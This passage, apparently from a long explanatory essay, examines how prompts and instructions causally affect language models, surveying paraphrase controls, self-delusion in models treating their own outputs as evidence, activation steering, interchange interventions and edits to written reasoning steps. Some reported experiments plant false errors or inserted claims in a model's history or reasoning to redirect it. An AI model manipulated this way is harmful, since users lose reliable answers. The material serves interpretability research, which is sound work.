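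An edit can cause a model's answers to change even if its effect is indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase. Because some answers change by chance when a prompt is repeated, Yang and colleagues also ran each MedPerturb prompt ten times and checked whether the edits changed the answers more than repetition did. They did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and 12 of these 14 had not stood out from the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues warn that the two tests work differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Adding "maybe" and "I think" to a patient's description did change what the models advised, and the paraphrases cast doubt only on whether the expressed uncertainty was responsible.

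The strongest evidence that meaning can be responsible comes from a check on the method. Yang and colleagues made the same gender swap in the MedPerturb cases but asked the models "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, compared with 3% and 0% after paraphrases. The swap altered the length, grammar and word frequencies of these descriptions exactly as much as it had when the question was about visiting a clinic. Those features therefore can't explain why it reversed nearly every answer to one question and did no more than a paraphrase on the other. (Altering a network's internal activity without touching the prompt is a more direct test of whether meaning carries the effect.)

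This matters for instructions because people write them to have large effects. A patient's gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis in the MedQA questions, so any real effect is likely to be small and hard to tell from the effect of rewording. Adding "Answer in French" is more like changing the patient's gender when the question is whether the patient is male, because the change should have a large effect on the answer.

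### Averaging over wordings

Epidemiologists who face several versions of a treatment can settle for an average. For an instruction with wordings w₁, w₂ and so on, one chooses how much weight Q(w) to give each, and defines the effect of the instruction on an output property A as

Σ Q(w) × P(A | do(w)) − P(A | no instruction)

An experimenter can estimate this by drawing a wording at random from Q each time. In the invented conciseness example, weighting the three wordings equally gives an average probability of 0.6 and an effect of 0.4. If 70% of users choose the weakest wording, 20% the middle one and 10% the strongest, the average is 0.42 and the effect is 0.22.

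Both numbers are well defined, but neither is *the* effect of asking for a concise answer. The average depends on how the wordings are weighted, and a developer would naturally weight each one by how often users type it. The average doesn't tell a particular user what to expect from her own wording. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction's meaning, because all the wordings might share some other property, such as making the prompt longer. Isolating that effect requires a comparison like Yang and colleagues' paraphrases.

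*Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators* (Okita, 2026) also tested an instruction to assume mastery of a concept, keeping the wording nearly fixed and varying only the concept. On 67 problems that the model usually got wrong, the instruction raised the share of correct answers by 0.219 with the most helpful concept, and by 0.039 with a concept from an unrelated area, such as a theorem about angles for an algebra problem. At first sight, the concept matters far more than the rest of the instruction.

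However, luck could explain most of the gap if the same answers were used both to choose the most helpful concept and to measure its effect. Okita compared 3 to 15 concepts per problem, with ten answers for each concept. When a model is right 30% of the time, its score over ten answers has a standard error of about 0.14, so the best of eight such scores will be about 0.2 too high on average even if no concept helps. The unrelated concept wasn't chosen for its score, so its score has no such bias.

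### Sets of prompts and sets of outputs

Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, define causes and effects as sets, so they do not need to find a single variable called "the instruction". For example, "asking for a progressive tone" is the set of all prompts that do so, and "being in a progressive tone" is the set of all outputs in that tone. They use sets because, as they point out, "the prompt has a causal effect on whether the output is about sports" is trivially true, and people want to know *which* prompts have that effect.

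Let K(p, A) be the probability that the output falls in set A when somebody sets the prompt to p. Let P(A) be the probability of A across the prompts people ordinarily use, weighted by how often they use them. A prompt p has an effect on A if K(p, A) differs from P(A). A set of prompts has an effect on A if at least one prompt in the set does.

Park and Zhou illustrate this with political tone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.3% of all outputs are politically progressive and another 0.3% are conservative. Asking for a progressive text might raise the progressive share to 90%, but its effect on the conservative share is negligible, because that share can fall by at most 0.3 points. If we instead compare only with prompts that ask for political text, and 30% of their outputs are conservative, asking for a progressive text lowers the conservative share from 30% to nearly zero. Similarly,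 Park and Zhou expect an instruction to answer in a neutral tone to have a marked effect after a political question and little or none elsewhere.

This gives causal claims about instructions an exact meaning without assuming that each instruction has one canonical wording. The ambiguity remains, but it can be stated explicitly. Somebody still has to decide which prompts count as asking for a progressive tone, and a set of prompts can count as a cause even if only one of them has an effect. Park and Zhou also define an average effect, which again requires a choice of weights, and a maximum effect, which describes only the most powerful prompt in the set. For someone who wants control, a stricter claim would be more useful, for example that *every* prompt in the set makes a progressive output at least 90% probable. The same notation can express this claim, and its truth wouldn't depend on which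 wording a user chose.

Comparing with ordinary use also makes the measured effect depend on what people usually ask for. If everyone began asking for progressive texts, P(A) would rise and the measured effect of asking for one would shrink, even though the model hadn't changed. Park and Zhou's framework also allows a comparison with a fixed control prompt, which avoids this problem. Their paper is purely mathematical, and they leave estimating these effects from data to future work.

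### Editing one concept at a time

Another option is to define the treatment so narrowly that its versions hardly differ. Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, have a language model list the concepts in a prompt and then add, remove or replace one of them. A second model answers the edited prompt, and an automatic rater checks whether the edit achieved some goal. The system uses many such trials to write a short list of the kinds of edit that work and the kinds that don't. Kalibhat and colleagues call this list a constitution, but it is a rulebook for editing prompts and plays no part in training.

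They tried three goals: getting answers of fewer than 50 words, turning a math problem into one that the model gets wrong but a computer algebra program can still solve, and making an image generator produce a picture that doesn't match its caption. To test a rulebook, they had a language model use it to predict whether new edits would succeed. The system then used the wrong predictions to revise the rulebook. They also counted how often a series of up to four edits reached the goal with and without the final rulebook.

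| Goal and model | Correct predictions, first rulebook | Correct predictions, final rulebook | Success without rulebook | Success with rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, GPT-5 | 93.9% | 96.1% | 32.7% | 86.0% |
| Short answers, GPT-4o | 93.3% | 95.8% | 29.9% | 49.2% |
| Wrong math answers, GPT-5 | 68.8% | 76.2% | 13.4% | 61.8% |
| Wrong math answers, o4-mini | 55.4% | 69.5% | 10.1% | 87.4% |
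| Mismatched images, Imagen 4 | 82.1% | 92.1% | 83.6% | 97.0% |

Across all 14 combinations of goal and model, the rulebook increased the success rate by an average of 186%. The rulebooks also differed between models. Adding an irrelevant variable to a math problem often made GPT-5 fail but had little effect on o4-mini or the Gemini 2.5 models.

The predictions matter more for the objection than the success rates do. A rule such as "state a word limit" mentions no particular wording, so if it correctly predicts what happens when somebody states a word limit in a new prompt, the wording can't be making much difference. By this standard, the edits aimed at short answers behave very much like well-defined causes. The edits to math problems do so less. Predictions about them were right 69.5% of the time, which is not so far above the 50% or so expected from guessing, since Kalibhat and colleagues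 balanced successes and failures in their data.

Even these edits aren't strictly atomic. Replacing "man" with "woman" in "a man and his son" also changes "his" to "her", and adding a variable to a math problem makes it longer. Kalibhat and colleagues compared guided edits with unguided ones, but not with paraphrases of the same length, so some of their rules may work because of these side effects. Kalibhat and colleagues also assume that the automatic rater is reliable.

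Still, the rulebooks suggest how to define a cause more precisely. The GPT-4o rulebook lists word counts and sentence limits among the edits that shorten answers, and vague descriptions of length among those that don't. "Asking for a short answer" covers both kinds of edit, much as total cholesterol covers both LDL and HDL, so "stating a word limit" is a better candidate for a single cause.

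## The objection that the model reads a prompt as evidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written. The words in a text are clues to things it doesn't state, such as who wrote it and why. "Write a short poem about the sea" might come from a school worksheet, where another exercise probably follows, or from a conversation, where a poem probably follows. Nothing in this training marks the sentence as a request. The objection is that the model therefore uses an instruction as evidence about the kind of document it appears in, and continues that document instead of doing what somebody asked.

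*A Tale of Two Structures* expresses this with a causal graph in which a hidden context produces the beginning of a text, and the context and the beginning together produce the rest. The graph gives different formulas for setting the beginning and for observing it:

P(rest | do(beginning)) = Σ P(context) × P(rest | beginning, context)

P(rest | beginning) = Σ P(context | beginning) × P(rest | beginning, context)

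Observing the beginning changes the probabilities of the contexts, and setting it doesn't. A language model learns the formula for observing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of documents are worksheets and 90% are conversations. The sentence requesting a poem occurs in 5% of worksheets and 0.1% of conversations. Another exercise follows it 90% of the time in worksheets and never in conversations. A reader who finds the sentence should think there is an 85% chance that the document is a worksheet and a 76% chance that an exercise comes next. If somebody inserted the sentence into randomly chosen documents, an exercise would follow only 9% of the time. A model that had learned the original documents perfectly would respond to the request for a poem with another exercise about three times in four.

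### Two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show what goes wrong when a model treats its own choices as evidence. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and either box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

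Let θ be the box with the prize and A the box that somebody opens. When the model sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert opens it when the prize isn't there. This is the right answer for someone watching the expert.

Now the model plays in place of the expert. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model gives each a probability of ½, and the program picks one at random, say box 1. The record then looks exactly as it would if the expert had opened box 1, so the same formula applies and the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same for box 2, although the true probability of a prize is still ½.

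The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. A random draw picks box 1 with some probability q wherever the prize is, so q replaces both the 1 and the 0:

P(θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. The prize's location is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and what the expert found. If the model could see where the prize was, the two calculations would agree.

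More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose the organizers waited for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it. The records would look the same, but opening box 1 would make a prize certain. To know which formula is right, one has to know whether the prize or the choice came first.

The general rule of Ortega and colleagues is that a model should condition on what comes from outside and treat its own outputs as interventions. (They mention a hypothesis that the brain does something similar with its own movements, which might be why people can't tickle themselves.)

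### How one error leads to the next

The mistake can reinforce itself over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates the expert without knowing which lever is best.

Suppose the program pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss is evidence against lever 3, since it is three times as likely if lever 3 isn't the best. But a model that treats the pull as the expert's choice also counts the pull as evidence, and the pull is six times as likely if lever 3 is the best. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds of lever 3 being the best, compared with any one other lever. In one run, the program pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won 5 times, although lever 1 was the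 best. Over the last five rounds of three such runs, it pulled lever 1 in 5 of 15 rounds. When the model treated the program's pulls as interventions, the program pulled lever 1 in 14 of 15. Three runs are only a demonstration, but the doubling follows from the probabilities alone.

The paper opens with an imagined conversation of the same kind. A customer asks a fast-food chatbot what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. She corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, and it agrees, but when she asks again it answers cheeseburgers again.

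Some invented numbers show why a correction might carry so little weight. Suppose the chatbot learned from transcripts in which employees had seen the menu and named the right dish 99% of the time, while customers were right 90% of the time. Burgers and tacos are equally likely at the start, and the chatbot says "cheeseburgers" by a random draw. If it then treats its own sentence as an employee's, the sentence favors burgers by 99 to 1. The customer's correction favors tacos by 9 to 1, which leaves burgers ahead by 11 to 1, a probability of about 92%. If it treated its own sentence as an intervention, only the customer's words would count, and the probability of burgers would be 10%. (This doesn't explain why the chatbot agrees in between.)

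*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar example. A model has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs a guess, "Maxwell", so the text now names Maxwell as the author. In the training text, people who named a paper's author had usually seen the title page, so the model continues as if the guess were true.

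The same behavior is right in fiction. If the model randomly makes the hero a sailor, the rest of the story should keep him one, because no fact outside the story could make that choice wrong. Ortega and colleagues also expect the error to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden information, as a menu pasted into the prompt would.

### Setting a prompt and reading it

The user intervenes on the model because she sets the program's input from outside, and she affects the answer only through that input. How the model represents her act is a separate question, so she can intervene even if the model's internal calculation treats her prompt as an observation that is evidence of some hidden context.

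Suppose a forecasting computer reads Woodward's nailed barometer dial through a camera. When the dial is nailed at "low", the computer's formula treats the reading as evidence and predicts a storm. The forecast is unfounded, but nailing the dial did cause it. Likewise, typing the sentence about the poem has a real causal effect on the program, which then writes another exercise with probability 0.76. The 9% figure is for a different intervention, on documents in the world.

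So the objection doesn't refute the claim that prompts are causes, but it changes what effects we should expect them to have. Correlations in training determine an instruction's effect, which may differ from what the model was instructed to do.

Douglas and colleagues give an example in which the prompt in effect tells the model to win. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a game that starts with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other game loses. A model learns from records of games in which the players chose at random, and each record begins with a mark showing whether the game was won or lost. To get good play, a user writes the mark for "won" and lets the model continue the record.

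Of the random players' games, one in eight is a win with three diamonds and one in four is a win that starts with a heart. Two-thirds of their wins therefore start with a heart, and so do two-thirds of all the model's games. The model wins 67% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the random players, but it would win every game if it always chose diamonds. The mark clearly causes more wins, but it does so by making the model play like past winners. Random players who start with a diamond usually lose, so most of those winners started with a heart.

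A model is sometimes right to treat a prompt as evidence. *A Tale of Two Structures* classes prompting as an intervention, so on its account the formula for observing is the wrong one to use. Ortega and colleagues class the user's words as observations and object only to treating the model's own words that way. Which classification is right depends on how the words got into the prompt. A user who asks for a poem usually wants one, so her request is good evidence of what she wants, but a prompt that an experimenter chose by tossing a coin is not evidence of what the experimenter wants. In the worksheet example, the model draws its conclusions from documents that contain the sentence, when the relevant population is people typing into a chatbot. Further training on conversations in which requests get answers changes the population the model draws on, so that predicting what comes next and doing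 what the user asked give the same output, at least for requests like those in the conversations.

Another remedy is to state the hidden context in the prompt, since the two formulas agree once the context is known. *A Tale of Two Structures* had models write articles from prompts ranging from a few keywords to long excerpts of a human original. More information didn't always make the articles statistically more like human writing, and on one measure a summary produced less human-like articles than a list of keywords.

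### Training on the model's own outputs

Ortega and colleagues propose a method they call counterfactual teaching to prevent self-delusion. The model makes its own choice and the game continues from there, but an expert who knows the hidden facts also reveals what she would have done, and training moves the model's probabilities toward her choice. The expert has to be available during training, because old records don't show what she would have done after a choice she never made.

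Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining a model on its own outputs and their results is enough. If the model opens boxes at random and keeps records, half the records show a frog. The choice in these records doesn't depend on where the prize is, so the probability of a prize given that the model opened box 1 is ½, the same as when somebody sets the choice. In the card game, each round of retraining on the games the model won doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches the best possible play in games of this general kind, as long as the model initially gives every move some probability.

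They tested the cure for self-delusion on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every training game and five varied. The training records showed games played by experts who always knew the whole code. A small model trained on these records could only guess the five varying positions, but once it had set them, it predicted that the lock would open. Retraining it on its own games, with the failures labeled, made it much better at predicting when it would fail. The gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no gap. But the share of games in which it opened the lock hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

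In tic-tac-toe, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it was prompted to win and moved first. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

Douglas and colleagues think that training with human feedback helps chatbots in the same way, since it too uses the model's own outputs, but they experimented only on toy games. Esanu disagrees in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, a philosophical discussion of Ortega and colleagues' argument. Esanu argues that human feedback reduces exposure bias, the mismatch that arises because a model learns from human text but has to continue its own, and leaves the confounding in place. Esanu doesn't test this either. The answer probably depends on what the human judges know. Training weakens the link between a confident statement and its truth if the judges check the name "Maxwell" against the paper and mark the answer as wrong,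 but not if they merely prefer confident answers.

### Tests on chatbots

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on the question, although none was designed to settle it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

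The more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in the history, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion weights were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but their accuracy also fell as the number of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are continuing the text in the most likely way, and compare the effect to a drift toward a personality that makes mistakes. If so, the history serves as evidence that whoever wrote it is bad at arithmetic.

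Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, didn't show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. This result fits the argument of Douglas and colleagues, because the models' developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful outputs. But Sinha and colleagues point out that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the input and that the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which could also explain the result. Deleting the history also helped models without a thinking mode. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of ignoring earlier turns.

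Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In the simplest case the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 models without a reasoning mode, models recovered from an error about a third as often when it appeared in their own answer as when it appeared in the user's message, an average shortfall of 64.5%. Under Ortega and colleagues' rule, a model should give its own words less weight as evidence than the user's. These models do distinguish between the two, but they give their own words more weight.

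The size of the blind spot depends partly on the use of planted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The design also doesn't distinguish the effect of who wrote the words from the effect of whose turn they appear in. Models may simply have learned that assistants in transcripts seldom contradict themselves halfway through an answer.

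Tsui's evidence about training supports this last explanation. In five ordinary datasets for training chatbots, the median example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training a Llama model on 5,306 solutions from one of the reasoning-model datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Other models had written those solutions, so training on a model's own outputs isn't the only way to reduce the blind spot.

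Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89%. In ordinary text, a second look tends to follow "Wait", even though the word isn't an instruction to check. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling models to check their answers didn't fully remove the influence of earlier errors. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the results are what one would expect if words affect a model through what usually follows them.

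*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test that comes close to self-delusion in the original sense. The experimenters interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence claiming that the model had looked at the grid again, which it had not, and that the correct move was the one it currently ranked second. When the move the model would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, it switched to the inserted move every time. Even at probabilities of 0.95 and above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. The experimenters also tried a neutral sentence of similar form, and they attribute most of the effect to what the inserted sentence claimed rather than to the extra text.

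## How an instruction's effect travels through the network

Researchers can record and alter a model's intermediate results while it computes an output from a prompt. This lets them look for the results that carry an instruction's effect, and check whether those results depend on the instruction's meaning or on its exact wording.

### Activations

The network first converts each token into a list of numbers, usually a few thousand. It then updates these lists in a series of steps called layers. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, for example, has 32 layers. At each layer, the network adds something to every token's list, calculated from that list and the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, it uses the final token's list to compute the scores for the next token. Researchers call the numbers in these lists activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt.

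With fixed weights, an instruction can affect the output only through the activations, so the activations as a whole mediate its effect. That is true of any prompt and doesn't explain much. It would be more informative to find a small subset of the activations, such as those for one token at one layer, that represents the instruction and controls whether the output complies. I'll call such a subset an internal state.

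### Swapping one state

Researchers can find out what a state does through an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on two inputs, copy the state from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the sum in a particular state, and then adds the third.

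Suppose the state holds the sum of the first two numbers. When the network adds 1, 3 and 5 to get 9, the state should be 1 + 3 = 4. When it adds 4, 5 and 6 to get 15, the state should be 4 + 5 = 9. Copying the state from the second run into the first should then produce 9 + 5 = 14. If the state instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the swap would produce 1 + 11 = 12, and if the network didn't use the state at all, the output would stay at 9. All three networks add correctly, so their answers to ordinary addition problems wouldn't distinguish them.

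If the predicted output appears for every pair of inputs, the two-step sum is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that this simple model correctly predicts the effect of intervening on the network. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can answer every question correctly and still fail some of the swaps.

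In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) tested how the words of an instruction affect a model's answer. One of their prompts lists "fruit: mango, metal: iron" and then asks for the fruit. They replaced the model's internal state at the word "fruit" in the request with the state from a run that asked for the metal, and checked whether the answer changed from "mango" to "iron". They repeated the test at every layer of three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and also used two other simple tasks.

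Swapping the instruction word's state in the early layers usually changed the answer, as expected, because a swap before the first layer is equivalent to typing the other word. After a certain layer, which varied with the task and the model, the swap almost never changed the answer, apparently because the necessary information had already passed from the instruction to later tokens. Swapping the state at the last token of the prompt showed roughly the reverse pattern, with no effect in the early layers of the largest model and some effect in later layers. The transfer occurred at about the same depth when the task had two steps.

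Pola and Balasubramanian also swapped states at words that were the same in both prompts. This never changed an answer, and couldn't have, because the swapped states were identical. In their examples these words come before the instruction, and a Llama model computes each token's activations only from that token and earlier ones. The experiment also used one-word answers, whereas in a longer answer the calculation for each new token can draw on the instruction again.

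### Adding an instruction without writing it

If an internal state represents an instruction, adding that state to a model's activations should have some of the effect of typing the instruction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, using four models with up to 9 billion weights. They ran each model on many requests with and without an instruction such as "use JSON format", recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. Averaging should cancel the effects of individual requests and leave the effect of the instruction.

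Suppose a list had only two numbers, and the instruction changed the average from (1, 2) to (5, 2). The direction is then an increase in the first number. If the list for a new request without the instruction is (0, 7), the experimenter changes it to (5, 7), raising the first number to its average under the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues used this method, called activation steering, at one layer and at every token, including those of the answer.

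On 163 prompts about format with the written instruction removed, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident and about 30% of the time with steering. With the written instruction alone they complied 60% to 90% of the time, and adding steering noticeably helped two of the four models. So the directions carry part of the effect of the written instructions, but much less than all of it. Some of the loss comes from averaging. For example, one instruction required the answer to end with a particular sentence, but that sentence differed between prompts, so the average direction couldn't specify it.

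A steering direction also allows gradual control. When a model was asked for a film plot, its answer shrank from 324 words to 228, 81 and 23 as the strength of the "be brief" direction rose from 0 to 5, 20 and 40. Stolfo and colleagues derived this direction from vague requests for brevity, but it also made models obey limits of one to five sentences more often. That looks like transfer between wordings, though any push toward shorter answers, even one unrelated to the stated limit, would help a model stay under a maximum length.

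The direction for instructions like "ensure the word does not appear" unexpectedly made the forbidden word more probable, the same problem as with "do not mention elephants". The network's state at the end of the prompt contained the word but apparently little of the prohibition. When a written prohibition works, the prohibition must therefore travel by some other route, or in a form that averaging loses. Stolfo and colleagues made the word less probable by finding the direction for *including* it and subtracting that direction.

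Gemma 2 comes in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. Directions from the instruction-tuned version also worked in the base version, and in the smaller Gemma 2 model they worked better than the base version's own. This suggests that the further training built on states the base version already used. Because the instruction-tuned version started from the base version's weights, the result is only weak evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

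Steering sometimes produced nonsense or repetition, and *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how text generally tends to get worse when steering emphasizes the instruction too much. The directions also contain more than the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues found that the German direction favored common German words, but the Urdu direction favored "Islam" and "Pakistan".

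### Meaning or wording

If an internal state carried only an instruction's meaning, it would be the same for every paraphrase. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) tested this by transferring states between prompts that described the same thing in different words. The transfers still mostly worked, but less often than when the wording stayed the same. Averaging the state over four phrasings appeared to reduce this drop, presumably because the average cancels some of what is specific to each phrasing. *Representations in Motion* (2026) notes that directions found in earlier research don't always transfer cleanly to new phrasings.

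A prompt may also do more than add one fixed direction to the model's state. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same stories or images with two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They then looked for a formula to turn the state under one question into the state under the other. The simplest formula adds the same numbers to every state, as steering does. More flexible ones can also rotate and stretch the whole arrangement of states, or make each new number a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant (an affine formula).

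The researchers fitted the formulas on some of the stories and images and tested them on others by replacing the state at the last token of the prompt with the formula's output and letting the model answer. Adding fixed numbers accounted for the largest share of the change in the activations and moved the answers considerably closer to those for the second question. Each more flexible formula brought the answers closer still. The affine formula was the first to come close to reproducing how the states grouped the material, for example by emotion instead of by topic. This makes sense if a question both adds something of its own, the same for every story, and changes which facts about the story the state emphasizes.

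Cheng and Kriegeskorte report that the formulas remained largely stable when they reworded the second question. Together with the transfers between paraphrases, this suggests that an instruction's effect depends mostly on its meaning and partly on its wording. That supports treating similar wordings as roughly one cause, and it fits the finding that paraphrases have some effects of their own.

### A state that can be read but does not control

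Activations can predict what a model will write without causing it, just as a barometer reading can predict a storm. A probe is a formula that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the model will refuse a request. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain that information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as "respond in JSON" and "respond in plain prose". They tested how eight models responded when one was the developer's standing instruction and the other came from the user. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of conflicts, although it nearly always obeyed either instruction when it was given alone. A probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt predicted which side would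 win with 97% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A predictor given only the conflicting instructions and their phrasing reached 80%, so the activations contained further information about the outcome.

The researchers then used four of the conflicts to test whether steering could make the model follow the developer. Without steering, it did so 13.2% of the time. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6% and also caused refusals and repetition. The researchers had also found a separate direction for each conflict, and steering along the average of these four raised the rate to 53.0%. When applied at the same strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual directions reached between 11% and 26%.

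The best direction for reading can be a poor one for steering. As an invented example, suppose one activation is higher by 10 when the developer is going to win, but varies by about 10 for other reasons. Another is higher by only 1, but varies by only about 0.1 for other reasons. The second predicts the winner far better, so a probe will rely almost entirely on it. But later layers may use only the first, and then changing the second has no effect on what the model writes.

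The improvement to 53% was also uneven. The experimenters tried each of the four conflicts both ways round, and in two of the eight arrangements the model still almost never followed the developer. They sensibly counted only intelligible answers, since one setting appeared to raise compliance to 27.6% while 98.3% of its texts were repetitive.

Steering experiments also need a control for size, because any large enough disturbance might change an answer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes an experiment with this control. The experimenters add the direction that separates two languages to test whether it can switch the language of the output. They also remove it, by setting the state to a fixed value along that direction and leaving everything else unchanged, to test whether the output language depends on it. Finally, they add random directions of the same size. If these also change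 the language, the effect isn't specific to the chosen direction.

### Looking for states that do control

Researchers can search for a state by its effects on the output, instead of finding a readable state and hoping it controls the output. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, did this with multiple-choice questions. One question asks the color of coconuts and labels its four options X, C, P and A, with the right answer second. In another question, the right answer is fourth. If part of the activations carries the position of the right answer, copying that part from the other question's run into the coconut question's run should make the model answer A, the fourth option. They trained a program to find a small group of directions for which such swaps work, using the model's own answers as the standard, so nobody had to supply the correct ones.

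A second program was trained to write a chosen position into these directions without copying it from another question. With this program, the smaller Gemma 2 model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% when the same kind of program worked in random directions. Requests about whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers succeeded only 63.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

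Muratore and Mathis could transfer a position from a question with digit labels to one with the original labels in 92% to 96% of cases, but the reverse transfer worked less than half the time. The model answered 95% of the questions with digit labels correctly, so it must partly have been getting the position in some other way. A state can therefore control the output in one kind of prompt but only partly control it in another. The study looked at answers rather than instructions, but there is no obvious reason why instructions should be simpler.

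### Editing the written steps

Some intermediate steps are in plain text. A model may fill in a checklist before giving a grade, or write out what each line of a program does before predicting its result. People like these steps partly because they can correct them, but a correction can change the final answer only if the answer depends on the steps.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four tasks in which the written steps fully determine the right answer. For example, a model might tick the first two items on a checklist worth 2, 3 and 3 points and give a grade of 5. If the experimenter then ticks the third item, the grade should become 8. The researchers measured how often a model's answer matched its own steps, and how often it matched both those steps and, after the edit, the edited ones. The second rate was on average about 20 percentage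 points lower on three of the tasks and about 7 points lower on the fourth.

When the largest model, with 235 billion weights, graded chemistry answers, its grade matched its own checklist 83% of the time and matched both the original and the edited checklist 70% of the time. When it predicted the result of a short program, its answer matched its own written steps 74% of the time and both versions of the steps 16% of the time. A model can hardly reach a grade without adding up the checklist, but a good one can work out a program's result from the program itself, which was still in the prompt. The written steps then match the answer because both come from the program, so editing the steps has little effect.

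Telling the models to trust the edited steps over everything else didn't reliably help. For one Qwen model, it raised the share that passed both checks from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training on examples of following the edits usually helped more, though not on fact-checking. Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected it. But the corrections were all on questions where the model had made a mistake, and those were probably harder.

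The gap nearly disappeared when the model only had to pass the steps to a separate program that computed the answer. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from difficulty with the computation. But this setup also prevents the model from ignoring the steps, so it can't show how much of the failure came from ignoring them and how much from the computation. This may not matter to someone designing a system, since the answer now depends on the steps either way.

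These failures contrast with the experiment in which a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning usually changed its next move. Written steps can strongly affect a model's output in one task and barely affect it in another, depending on what else in the prompt leads to an answer.

### What internal experiments can show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often overstate such results. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. A successful swap shows that changing a state is *sufficient* to change the output on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the state is necessary, because the network may have another route to the same output. For example, if either of two states can produce a French answer, removing only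 one will leave the answer in French, and that state will seem to have no effect even though adding it would have been enough to produce French.

Similarly, successful steering shows that an intervention can change the output, but not that the network has an internal variable for the concept. Steering along the Urdu direction changes several things at once. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that a direction works on new kinds of prompt, affects little else, and combines predictably with other interventions.

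They also doubt claims about single cases, such as that a model would have refused a particular request if one state had been different. This seems too cautious when the temperature is zero, since one can rerun the model with the state changed. Choosing the new value is harder. One can "remove" a state by setting it to zero, to an average over many prompts, or to its value in another run, and these may give different answers.

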